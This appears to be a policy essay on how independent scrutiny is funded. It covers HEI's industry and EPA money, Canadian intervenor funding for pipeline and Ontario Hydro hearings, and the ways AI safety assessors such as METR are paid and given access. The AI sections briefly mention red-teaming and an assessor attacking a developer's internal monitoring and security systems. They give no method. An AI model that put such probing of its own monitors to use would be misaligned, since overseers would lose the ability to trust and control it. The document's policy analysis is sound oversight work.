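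In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom published his own analysis of the American Cancer Society data and reported no significant link between fine particles and death. He argued that HEI's team should have reported how much its result depended on which pollution measurements it used. Krewski and several other scientists behind the earlier work replied that Enstrom had used a shorter follow-up and weaker controls, and that many later studies had found the link. Enstrom had earlier received tobacco industry money for a study of passive smoking. A study's funding can be a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show whether the findings are correct, so his critics were right to focus on his methods.

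Good research did not guarantee that regulators would act on it, either. HEI later commissioned three teams to look for harm from low levels of pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The EPA had early results from two of the teams when it reviewed its limits on particles. Its staff recommended tighter limits, but the agency left them unchanged in 2020.

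HEI's newer energy programme studies the air, water and noise pollution that people near oil and gas wells may be exposed to. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, help fund HEI, and in 2025 HEI thanked an employee of each for serving as a peer reviewer in the programme. They were two of about 20 reviewers, and HEI's list does not show what they reviewed or whether their comments changed anything. Industry staff may know things about drilling that academics do not, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Greenbaum's statement that sponsors have no involvement in review.

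The programme has still published findings that oil companies might not like. One study in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study sites. HEI could remove most of the doubt about its reviewers by publishing the industry comments alongside each report.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

HEI's accounts show how its sponsors' shares of its funding have changed. The table covers years ending on June 30 and leaves out smaller sources of income.

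| Year | EPA grants for air pollution research | EPA contracts for energy research | Industry contributions | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5.8 million | $0.5 million | $5.1 million | $12.5 million |
| 2020 | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | $5.3 million | $9.6 million |
| 2024 | $4.3 million | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $13.0 million |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.1 million | $5.3 million | $13.3 million |

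The EPA's grants to HEI for air pollution research almost halved between 2024 and 2025, while the industry's contributions barely changed. Of the combined total, the EPA's share fell from 45 to 30 per cent. This does not prove that the agency was withdrawing, because the grants were also low in 2020 and later recovered, and the industry figure may include money from outside the core sponsors. Counting its energy research contracts, the EPA still provided more than half of HEI's revenue in 2025, but those contracts do not replace grants for studying the health effects of traffic.

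HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in 2025, after a shortfall of $2.2 million the year before. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million, which would cover a little over two more years of losses that size, and donors had restricted the use of nearly two thirds of that. HEI still adopted a new research plan for 2025 to 2030 and expected to begin more studies in 2026, including work on satellite measurements of air pollution.

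Congress gave the EPA's science and technology account $744.2 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 1.6 per cent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*. If the EPA had cut HEI's 2025 air pollution grants by the same percentage, HEI would have lost only about $36,000. The agency's decisions about individual grants could affect HEI's funding far more.

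The main threat to HEI's balance may therefore come from the government rather than the companies. If the EPA stopped paying, HEI would depend on the industry whose pollution it studies and would lose the partner with the most reason to enforce its rules. HEI's fact sheet *Energy Research Program* (2025) overstates the protection when it claims that joint funding by industry and government "ensures" independence. The tobacco council had several funders too, but they all wanted the same answer. HEI's sponsors often want different answers, which gives each a reason to object if the other interferes.

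A fund supported only by AI companies would lack this advantage. The companies compete with one another, but they might all prefer not to hear that their technology needs stricter rules. The fund would also need a payer, such as a government or an insurer, that loses money or authority if the research is too reassuring. Without one, the rules on appointments matter even more.

### A checklist for independence

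The following questions apply to any developer that pays for research on its own technology, and a poor answer to one can undermine good answers to the others.

- **Who selects the questions, the researchers and the reviewers?** The payer can suggest topics, but a separate body should make the choices, and different people should review the results. It also matters who appoints that body. HEI's sponsors have a say over its board but not over its committees, whereas tobacco lawyers could bypass the scientific board altogether.
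- **Who sees the data?** The researchers need everything relevant to the question, including records from before and after the period that interests the payer. When privacy or security rules out publication, an independent team should be able to check the originals, as Krewski's did. For an AI company, those originals might include unreleased models and logs of what its agents did.
- **Who may publish?** The researchers should have a written right to publish after a fixed period, whatever they find. The payer may correct errors of fact and ask them to leave out details that would help an attacker, but someone else should settle any disagreement. The report should name the funder and list the analyses that found nothing.
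- **Who can withdraw the money, and how quickly?** A payer that can cancel next month can influence a study without ever mentioning it. Commitments should last longer than the research they fund, and a reserve should cover work in progress if a sponsor leaves. This applies to governments as well as companies.

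## Paying opponents to take part in public hearings

A neutral body like the Health Effects Institute leaves arguing against a project to others, and Canada has experimented with paying those opponents. The money goes to intervenors, people or groups with the right to take part in a hearing on a project, who receive it beforehand so they can hire lawyers and experts. In the best-known case, the federal government paid intervenors in an inquiry into an Arctic gas pipeline. Ontario later passed a law that made the project's proponent pay, but let it expire in 1996.

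### The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry

In the early 1970s, a group of companies called Arctic Gas wanted to pipe natural gas from the Arctic to southern markets through the Mackenzie Valley, where Indigenous peoples had unsettled land claims. In 1974 the Canadian government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to hold hearings on the pipeline's social, environmental and economic effects.

Berger reported in *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (1977) that the oil and gas industry had spent about C$50 million on studies of the pipeline, and the government had spent C$15 million. He made everyone at the inquiry list the studies they held and hand over any that another party asked for. Opponents could then get the studies but still needed experts to assess them, such as an engineer to tell a village council whether a report on how frozen soil moves around a chilled pipe was right.

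Berger also thought that the companies' research could not replace an independent case for the environment. Arctic Gas had paid for extensive environmental studies, but it wanted to build the pipeline. He called this a legitimate interest that might still conflict with protecting the environment, and he wanted to hear from a group whose only interest was protecting it. He argued that the public benefits when an inquiry hears such groups, though he did not claim that they speak for the whole public.

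A group that wanted funding had to show that:

- it represented a clear interest that the inquiry ought to hear;
- separate representation of that interest would contribute substantially to the inquiry;
- it had a record of concern for the interest and commitment to it;
- it could not afford to represent the interest adequately by itself;
- it had a clear plan for the money and could account for it.

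Lucas (2016) writes in *Another Favourite Supreme Court of Canada Case* that these criteria have become the "gold standard" for later schemes. Groups that met the criteria could spend the money without approval from the government or the inquiry, but had to account for it.

The government gave intervenors about C$1.7 million. This was about a third of the inquiry's total cost, which Valiante and Bogart put at C$4.8 million and UBC's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* gives as C$5.3 million. The recipients included Indigenous organisations, an environmental coalition, and northern towns and businesses, and not all of them opposed the pipeline.

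The industry also paid for scrutiny of its own plan. It gave a panel of experts, the Environment Protection Board, C$3.5 million, twice what all the government-funded groups received in total. After four years of study, the panel published a report that criticised much of the Arctic Gas proposal, and its members gave evidence at the inquiry. Berger wrote that the industry had not tried to interfere. A company can evidently pay for criticism without interfering, but the industry had set up the panel itself, and nothing obliged it to do so.

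Berger recommended against building a pipeline across the northern Yukon, and said the government should postpone one in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years while it settled Indigenous land claims. Lucas notes that Indigenous intervenors had argued for exactly this. But Berger might have reached the same conclusion without funding anyone. Almost a thousand people also spoke at informal hearings in 35 northern communities, where they needed neither a lawyer nor a grant, and Berger valued these hearings above all for what they taught him about the land claims.

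He thought the money had proved useful, though he had recommended the programme himself. Critics complained that it was too little, since the environmental group it funded nearly went bankrupt. They also complained that it had not brought major new interests into the debate.

The government chose a route along the Alaska Highway instead, but that pipeline did not go ahead either. Lucas blames a weak economy and a delay that environmental intervenors caused at a separate hearing before the National Energy Board, the federal regulator. They objected that the board's chairman had helped to plan one of the pipelines before his appointment. The Supreme Court agreed that people could reasonably suspect him of bias, which made the board's process void.

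### From one-off grants to a law

Other Canadian inquiries copied Berger's approach, but intervenors could not know in advance whether they would get any money. The *Summary of Submissions on Funding* (1987), from a public inquiry in Nova Scotia, reports that Justice Parker treated funding at one federal inquiry as a matter for his discretion and declined to recommend it. A review of the weedkiller alachlor paid intervenors C$127,500 but held back half of each award, which caused them problems.

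Government money also raised doubts about impartiality. *Public Participation in the Environmental Assessment and Review Process* (Cooper, 1988) examined a C$500,000 programme that helped remote settlements take part in a review of low-level military flying over Labrador and Quebec. A federal department that had helped set up an independent funding committee withdrew from it, then supported a pro-development group after the committee had paid out the grants. Cooper thought this put the programme's credibility in doubt.

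Some regulators could instead order a company to pay intervenors' costs after a hearing. Awards depend mainly on whether an intervenor helped the regulator reach its decision, which discourages frivolous interventions. But a group has to raise the money first, without knowing whether it will be repaid. Large awards can also be politically risky. In 1984, after British Columbia's utilities commission awarded C$357,000 in a single hearing, mostly to environmental and Indigenous groups, the provincial government took away its power to award costs.

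Two Ontario tribunals tried to combine the approaches by ordering companies to pay costs in advance. In 1985 a court ruled that this was intervenor funding, which only the legislature could authorise. For the next few years the Ontario government itself funded intervenors in selected hearings. The legislature then passed the Intervenor Funding Project Act, which was based on the argument from gain and took effect on April 1, 1989.

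### How Ontario's law worked

The Act covered hearings before the Ontario Energy Board, which regulated energy prices among other things, the Environmental Assessment Board, and joint boards that heard several environmental applications together. The Government of Ontario's *Intervenor Funding Project Act* (1990) sets out the procedure:

1. **The hearing waited.** Once the board had decided who could intervene, it could not go on until the deadline for funding applications had passed or a separate panel had decided every application.
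2. **The panel named who would pay.** This could be the organisation behind the project or anyone else likely to gain a lot of money from the decision. A company that objected could have a hearing about it, and the panel could also decide that nobody should pay.
3. **The panel decided who was eligible.** The issue had to affect a significant part of the public and not just private interests. The panel then weighed eight considerations. These were essentially Berger's five, with the last split in two, plus whether the group had tried to raise money elsewhere and whether it had tried to join forces with similar groups.
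4. **The panel limited the amount.** It allowed private lawyers only the legal aid rate, set a ceiling on other expenses and subtracted any money that the group could reasonably get elsewhere.
5. **The proponent paid on a schedule that the panel set.** If this would cause serious financial hardship, the panel could reduce or refuse the award.
6. **The intervenor opened its books to the board.** If a group broke the conditions without a reasonable excuse, the board could make it repay the proponent. Its directors and officers were personally liable too.

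The panel was not fully separate from the board, because it usually consisted of one board member picked by the board's chair. That member could not decide anything else in the hearing, so the people judging the project did not also decide which of its opponents deserved money. The proponent could argue its case before the panel but had no vote.

Some of the safeguards against waste made it harder to take part. A volunteer might hesitate to become a director of a group if a bookkeeping failure could cost them their savings. The law also did not cover travel for a group's own members, which was a serious problem for Indigenous participants spread across northern Ontario. The Environmental Assessment Board sometimes avoided this restriction by treating Indigenous elders as consultants, whose travel it could cover.

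A group could ask for more money during the hearing if the first award was too small. The boards mostly reserved this for unexpected developments, such as new issues or another party's evidence taking longer than planned. At the end of the hearing, a group could also apply for costs, minus the funding it had already received.

### Three years, and one enormous case

In the Act's first three years, panels awarded C$25 million to 71 applicants in 22 hearings, Valiante and Bogart report. Of that, C$23 million, or 92 per cent, went to a single case about Ontario Hydro's 25-year plan for the province's electricity supply. That case raised the averages to about C$1.1 million per hearing and C$350,000 per applicant.

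The other 21 hearings shared about C$2 million, or roughly C$95,000 each. Individual awards ranged from C$600 to C$300,000 and averaged about C$50,000. The median was C$21,000 at the Environmental Assessment Board and C$30,000 at the Ontario Energy Board, so a few large awards pulled the average up. Valiante and Bogart thought these amounts reasonable and in some cases low. But the Act did not make proponents disclose their own spending on a hearing, so the two sides' resources were hard to compare.

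An average of C$50,000 implies about 40 awards outside the Hydro case. That leaves about 31 applicants in the Hydro hearing, who received an average of about C$740,000 each. These estimates are rough because the totals are rounded, but they suggest that the average Hydro intervenor received about 15 times as much as one elsewhere.

Anyone copying Ontario's law should expect many small bills for helping residents respond to things like a landfill or an increase in gas prices, and occasionally a huge bill, as in the Hydro case. The law looks inexpensive without that case, but leaving it out as an outlier would be misleading. The law set no limit on the total that a proponent might have to pay, and opponents need the most help with the largest projects.

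Probe International's *Reforming environmental assessments* (1993) estimates that assessing the Hydro plan cost the public between C$100 million and C$200 million, about half of it before the hearing began. Even at C$23 million, intervenor funding would then be only 12 to 23 per cent of the total. Probe International called the hearing a "zoo", where more than 100 parties could all cross-examine witnesses and there was more paper than they or the board could have absorbed. Its sister organisation, Energy Probe, had taken part as an intervenor.

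Ontario Hydro belonged to the province and recovered its costs from its customers, so they paid for both sides of the argument. A private company with competitors could not have passed on these costs so easily, and would probably have fought harder to reduce them.

### Testing the charge of delay

Valiante and Bogart evaluated the Act in 1992, including complaints that it added substantial time to hearings, mainly benefited lawyers and consultants, and removed the discipline of spending one's own money. They concluded that the available evidence did not support these complaints, and that most of the intervenors, boards and proponents who made submissions disagreed with the complaints.

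This finding warrants caution. Three Ontario ministries paid for the evaluation, and Valiante and Bogart say they sympathise with funding schemes. Intervenors had an obvious reason to praise a law that paid them. Support from proponents is more persuasive, because they had to provide the money. But an opinion about delay is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar hearings with and without funding, which Valiante and Bogart's article does not provide. They also finished their evaluation before the Hydro case ended.

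The law caused some delay, because the hearing could not proceed until the panel had dealt with every application. Funding could also lengthen the hearing. If 30 groups each questioned a witness for an hour, that witness would be on the stand for about a week. The panel's preference for groups that joined forces was one way to limit this.

Funded intervenors can also widen the scope of a hearing. Energy Probe wanted to discuss privatisation, which was not an alternative to the plan that Hydro had put forward. The board agreed to hear the issue, and electricity distributors went to court to stop it. The Ontario Divisional Court upheld the board's decision in *Municipal Electric Association v. Environmental Assessment Board* (1992).

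Hydro withdrew its plan in January 1993, before the board had ruled on it. By then Hydro had paid C$23 million to intervenors and spent nearly two years presenting its own evidence at the hearings. Someone who thinks that funded opponents block projects could point to this case.

But Hydro's need for the power stations had also largely disappeared. When it proposed the plan, its president warned that Ontario would face crippling shortages by the mid-1990s without new plants, and called this a "certain, irrefutable fact". According to Electricity Forum's *Ontario asked to turn down power expansion*, a recession followed within two years, electricity use fell and Hydro had a surplus. The Northern Miner's *OMA alarmed by revised Hydro plan* reported that Hydro cut its forecast of annual demand growth from 2.3 to 1 per cent as the hearings entered their second year. In a summary of the plan published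 that year, Ontario Hydro (1992) deferred the need for major new sources of supply. Hydro also declared a moratorium on building nuclear plants.

The fall in demand is enough to explain Hydro's withdrawal. Hydro first lowered its forecasts, then put off the plants, and only then gave up on the hearing. If the money paid to opponents had stopped the plan by itself, we would expect Hydro to have withdrawn while it still needed the plants.

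The intervenors' questions may still have encouraged Hydro to rely more on saving electricity, though the recession would have pushed it in the same direction. The new forecast was not obviously right at the time. Mining companies, which used a lot of power, worried that Hydro was counting on savings that nobody had ever achieved.

The long hearing may also have saved money, though only by luck. If Hydro had won quick approval in 1990 or 1991, it might have started building before it realised that demand had collapsed, and its customers would have had to pay for plants they did not need. But if demand had grown as Hydro first expected, the same delay could have contributed to shortages. One case is not enough to show how often delay has either effect.

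### Why the law lapsed

The Act was a pilot project, due to be repealed on April 1, 1992 unless the government postponed the date. After the 1992 evaluation, the government extended it for four years and was expected to prepare a permanent law. None had followed by June 1995, when the Progressive Conservatives under Mike Harris won the provincial election.

The Intervenor Funding Project Act expired on April 1, 1996, after a notice of its end appeared on the government's environmental registry in March. The toxicologist Poh-Gek Forkert describes the expiry in an article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, which argues for restoring the funding. Environmental groups protested that companies and governments would now have an advantage in hearings, but the Harris government refused a formal request to re-enact the law.

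The government's broader wish to reduce regulation probably explains the end of the funding better than austerity, which Forkert blames. Proponents paid for the funding, so ending it would have saved the provincial budget little directly, though it did relieve public bodies that were proponents themselves, such as Ontario Hydro and towns that wanted to open landfills. Winfield and Jenish (1999), in *Ontario's Environment and the Common Sense Revolution*, note that Harris had promised to eliminate any business regulation that his government could not justify within 12 months of taking office. They found that it then weakened most of the province's main environmental laws and reduced the public's opportunities to take part in decisions. Their institute campaigned for environmental protection, but they support this finding with a long and specific list of changes.

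Because the law had an expiry date, a government that disliked it could let it lapse without defending a repeal in the legislature or showing that the scheme had failed. By contrast, ending the US funding minimum for research on the ethics of genetics would have meant persuading Congress to change the law. A pilot needs a date for review, but Ontario could have made the funding continue unless legislators voted to stop it.

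In 2005 an advisory panel to a later Ontario government recommended funding community groups in proportion to the size and nature of each project. The government did not adopt the idea.

A similar federal bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-229* from the 1996–97 session, would have made proponents fund intervenors in reviews of projects that affected the environment or the public interest. It did not become law, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to provide for funding for intervenors in hearings*. In an earlier debate on such a bill, recorded by openparliament.ca (1995), a speaker warned that so many projects need federal approval that the scheme might become unmanageable. He also expected groups to sue if they did not get funding, and new groups to form because money was available. Ontario's panels partly addressed this last worry by considering whether a group had an established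 record of concern.

### Public funding and unmet demand

The federal government had meanwhile set up its own programme to pay participants in environmental reviews. Starting in 1991, it allocated C$8.5 million over six years, or about C$1.4 million a year for the whole country, while Ontario Hydro alone had to pay C$23 million for one hearing. But unlike Ontario's programme, the federal one paid people to take part before the hearing stage, when a project is easier to change.

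In the 2000s, companies proposed another gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. Park reported in *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding* that 36 groups applied for money to analyse the technical evidence. Government agencies gave 19 of them a total of C$380,000, a tenth of what the 36 had sought. Three environmental organisations that had jointly asked for almost C$80,000 received C$15,000. A spokeswoman for one said this was not enough to review thousands of pages of technical material. In total, the government planned to spend C$1.5 million on participation, less than 0.01 per cent of the project's C$16 billion cost.

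Low funding did not make the process quick. The companies applied in 2004 and received approval, with 264 conditions, in 2010. Lucas attributes part of the delay to court challenges by First Nations, including one over the right to be consulted. The companies never built the pipeline, because of a recession and the rapid growth of shale gas. The review of the 1970s pipeline, in which intervenors received a third of the inquiry's budget, had taken about half as long. The two processes differed in too many ways to show that funding speeds up a review, but they give reason to doubt that a project will move faster if its opponents have little money.

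The shortage was similar when Trans Mountain applied to expand its oil pipeline to the Pacific coast. The regulator, the National Energy Board, announced C$1.5 million for intervenors in July 2013. A year later it had already allotted about C$2.4 million, and 250 intervenors had not yet applied. It raised the limit to C$3 million and brought the deadline forward by more than a month, partly to avoid appearing to invite applications for money it did not have. Ninety-five applicants asked for more than C$24 million, and the board offered C$3,085,370 to 72 of them, according to its *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing for Trans Mountain*.

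That is about 13 per cent of what they had requested. Requests may overstate need, because a group that expects a partial award has a reason to ask for more than it can use. But several First Nations received only the cost of sending one or two people to the hearing, while one Indigenous collective received C$550,000. Indigenous groups got 79 per cent of the money, which left about C$650,000 for environmental organisations, landowners and residents. A residents' group in Burnaby that opposed the pipeline received C$40,000 plus travel costs for two people.

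The table compares these awards with Ontario's. It does not adjust for inflation, so it understates how much the earlier awards were worth.

| Hearing | Who paid | Total awarded | Recipients | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario Hydro plan | Ontario Hydro | C$23 million | About 31 (estimate) | About C$740,000 |
| 21 other Ontario hearings, 1989–92 | Each project's proponent | C$2 million | About 40 (estimate) | About C$50,000 |
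| Second Mackenzie pipeline, technical analysis | Government agencies | C$380,000 | 19 | C$20,000 |
| Trans Mountain expansion | Federal regulator's programme | C$3.1 million | 72 | About C$43,000 |

Trans Mountain was one of Canada's most disputed projects, yet its intervenors received about as much each as people in Ontario's routine hearings two decades earlier. This is probably largely because of how the amounts were set. Ontario's panels considered what each group needed and charged the proponent. The federal regulator divided a fixed sum, so each additional intervenor left less for the others.

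A company cannot easily plan for an open-ended bill like Hydro's, but a fixed sum can be far too small. Berger suggested judging intervenor funding against the cost of the project and what the companies had spent on their own evidence. His intervenors received about 3 per cent of what the industry had spent on studies. If the law made the proponent disclose its spending, a panel could set the total this way and then divide the money by need. The proponent would know roughly what to expect, and could reduce the bill only by spending less on its own case.

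## Paying for independent assessors of AI companies

In the Canadian hearings, a regulator or a panel decided which critics received money and how much. Nobody does this for the organisations that test AI companies, so an independent assessor has to find its own income. It can charge the developer, apply to a pooled fund, ask donors, or work for a government. Whoever pays gains some influence over the work. The developer has some influence even if it pays nothing, because it can refuse access to its models.

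### Direct contracts

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. For each company, that averages at least $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

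A developer can quickly arrange a direct contract with an assessor, and a large consulting firm can hire people faster than a small charity. But the developer picks the firm and can decline to renew the contract. The contract may also limit what the firm publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the AI company's consent. Technology companies commonly insist on such clauses. But in AI, a trade secret, such as how a company trained a model, may also be the evidence an assessor needs to show that the model is dangerous.

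Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed the charge of 0.05 per cent of capital spending, cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning against direct payment. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help large organisations adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

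More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement, setting out minimum conditions for assessors. AFP reports that they wanted assessors to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would allow a flat fee, so Anthropic's payments for testing may be acceptable, but the other partnership is harder to reconcile with them.

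Anthropic requires, among other things, that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, could probably lose Anthropic as a client without much damage. But Faculty is much smaller, and it could depend on Anthropic if Anthropic's money pays for a large part of its staff.

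### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie based their July 2025 plan on TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. A qualified technician could have found the fault, but few owners had their boilers inspected. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

Under the plan, leading AI companies could pay the 0.05 per cent charge into an AI Assessment Fund, which would grow with the industry. Donors could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, partly because competitors who pool money can face antitrust problems. Companies and civil society would advise the nonprofit.

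The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor. Candidates would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). The fund would also approve testing methods and update them as the technology changed. It would then choose an assessor for each company and pay that assessor directly.

An assessor who worked with a single company would have to leave it after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation of assessors, cheaper insurance for companies that accept credible assessments, and liability laws that give companies a reason to want such assessments.

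Under this plan, a company could no longer choose its assessor or withhold the fee. But the plan does not specify who appoints the nonprofit's board, who may publish the results, or who would impose the sanctions. A company could also contribute to the fund and then refuse to admit the assessor the fund picked.

Rotation would be difficult while there are so few assessors. AI companies worry that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone who works inside one developer from working inside another at the same time. Under such a rule, a fund with five developers and three qualified organisations would always leave two developers without an assessor. Each new team would also need time to learn how the company works.

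Technical methods could reduce the worry about secrets. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. In a separate testing arrangement, Google could not see the evaluator's questions. These methods suit tests with fixed questions, but they would not help an assessor who needs to know what employees told their managers about a failed test.

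The Frontier Model Forum already has a small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. The forum announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, intended for independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cite this as a precedent for their plan. But a research grant does not oblige a developer to give anyone access, so the fund is weak evidence of whether companies would accept assessors they had not chosen. The initial sum was also only about what Koivula and Tlaie would collect from one company at the low end of their range.

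### How METR pays for its work

METR told CNBC (2026) that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face breach. In its *Featured Research*, METR says the same about its risk assessments in general. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that it puts independence first, but that this is expensive. METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because assessing a developer's safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for the developer.

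Donations pay for nearly all of this. An early large grant came through the Audacious Project, which raises money from groups of donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it provided about $38 million for a joint project on dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than five times its contributions in all of 2024. The money may take years to arrive, but it would cover METR's 2024 spending for more than eight years.

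METR does not want to keep spending at its 2024 rate. CNBC found that it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes has said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Another $50 million would therefore not buy a proportionate number of extra assessments, at least for a while.

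METR lists many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR discloses the gift, but readers cannot tell how much METR would have to pay if the companies stopped providing free tokens.

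Assessors also need AI models to do their own work. Mother Jones reports that METR and Redwood had so much material in the Hugging Face review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as significantly less reliable than human researchers. An assessor that works this way depends on AI companies as suppliers, even if it pays full price.

METR has been able to report bad news while refusing fees. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But the Hugging Face review shows that an unpaid assessor may still worry about its access to data and the company's influence on its report. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They then changed the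 structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This was unusually candid. Their concern may even have been in the public interest, since a harsher report would do little good if it were the last one. But it also gave OpenAI a form of influence over the report without any payment.

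### Donors who own shares in AI companies

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true, because METR's stated ban on funding covers employees of frontier AI companies but does not mention outside investors. One of its supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

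Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports the assessor Redwood with a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The listings may disappoint, but 1 per cent of the projected sum would give independent assessors $400 million a year.

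The newsletter itbb argues in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* that such giving is circular, because people who become rich from AI companies fund the organisations that evaluate those companies. Groups whose conclusions are compatible with the companies' continued growth then find money more easily, without anyone intending it. The newsletter found no evidence that personal ties to Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, so its argument is about incentives.

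A donor's financial incentive depends on whether they still own shares in the developer being assessed. Suppose a donor has $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an assessor $10 million. If the assessor's report lowers the share price by 2 per cent, the donor loses $20 million, twice the value of the gift. A donor who is worried enough about AI to make the gift may gladly accept that loss, but the assessor cannot be sure of this and may be more cautious than the donor would want. A donor who sold the shares before making the gift loses no money from an unfavourable report, but may still have friends at the company or feel loyal to it.

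Assessors can reduce the problem by publishing the size of each gift and whether the donor holds shares in a company they assess. METR's list of supporters does not give amounts, so readers cannot tell whether it depends on a few of them. A group can risk offending one of twenty equal donors, but probably not a shareholder who provides most of its money.

A fall in share prices may also lead AI companies to look for savings in their safety work just as the donors who pay for outside checks become poorer. Something like this happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund stopped paying for AI safety research and other work. Gifts paid several years in advance, or an endowment that holds no AI shares, would protect assessors from this.

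Even so, a donor with shares in AI companies has fewer ways to interfere than a developer does, because the donor cannot withhold a model, shut an investigator out of the building or redact a report.

### Governments as payers and testers

A government can pay outsiders to assess AI companies or employ assessors itself. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and these payments make up a small part of METR's income. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports METR financially, and it tests models with its own staff, as does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both agencies access to its systems at various stages of development. Anthropic found the agencies' national security expertise useful. Assessors outside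 government would struggle to match that expertise because much of it depends on secret information.

Public money frees assessors from the companies and their shareholders, but governments have interests too. AI has been a major driver of recent US economic growth, and President Trump has called talk of its risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An agency under him might hesitate to report that a leading American model was too dangerous to release. A government can also cut the funding, as the Health Effects Institute's accounts suggest. Anthropic described its work with both agencies as voluntary, so a company in that position could end a government's tests as easily as a charity's.

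The table summarises who holds power under each way of paying.

| Source of money | Who selects the assessor | Who can end the work | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract, which may require the developer's consent |
| Pooled fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | The fund | The fund, or a developer that refuses access | Not settled in the plan |
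| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, and developers choose whom to admit | Donors or the developer | The assessor, within limits it agrees with the developer |
| Public money | A government agency | The government, or the developer if access is voluntary | The agency, within limits set by secrecy and its agreement with the developer |

Changing the payer therefore solves only part of the problem. Unless a law guarantees access, the developer can stop the work in every case.

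### Anthropic's promise and METR's access

An embedded assessor has continuing access inside a developer instead of receiving a finished model to test. In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such assessors and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would match this.

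But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The two sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed part of their account when it said it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators new to the company.

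By October 15 Anthropic had agreed to much better terms with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

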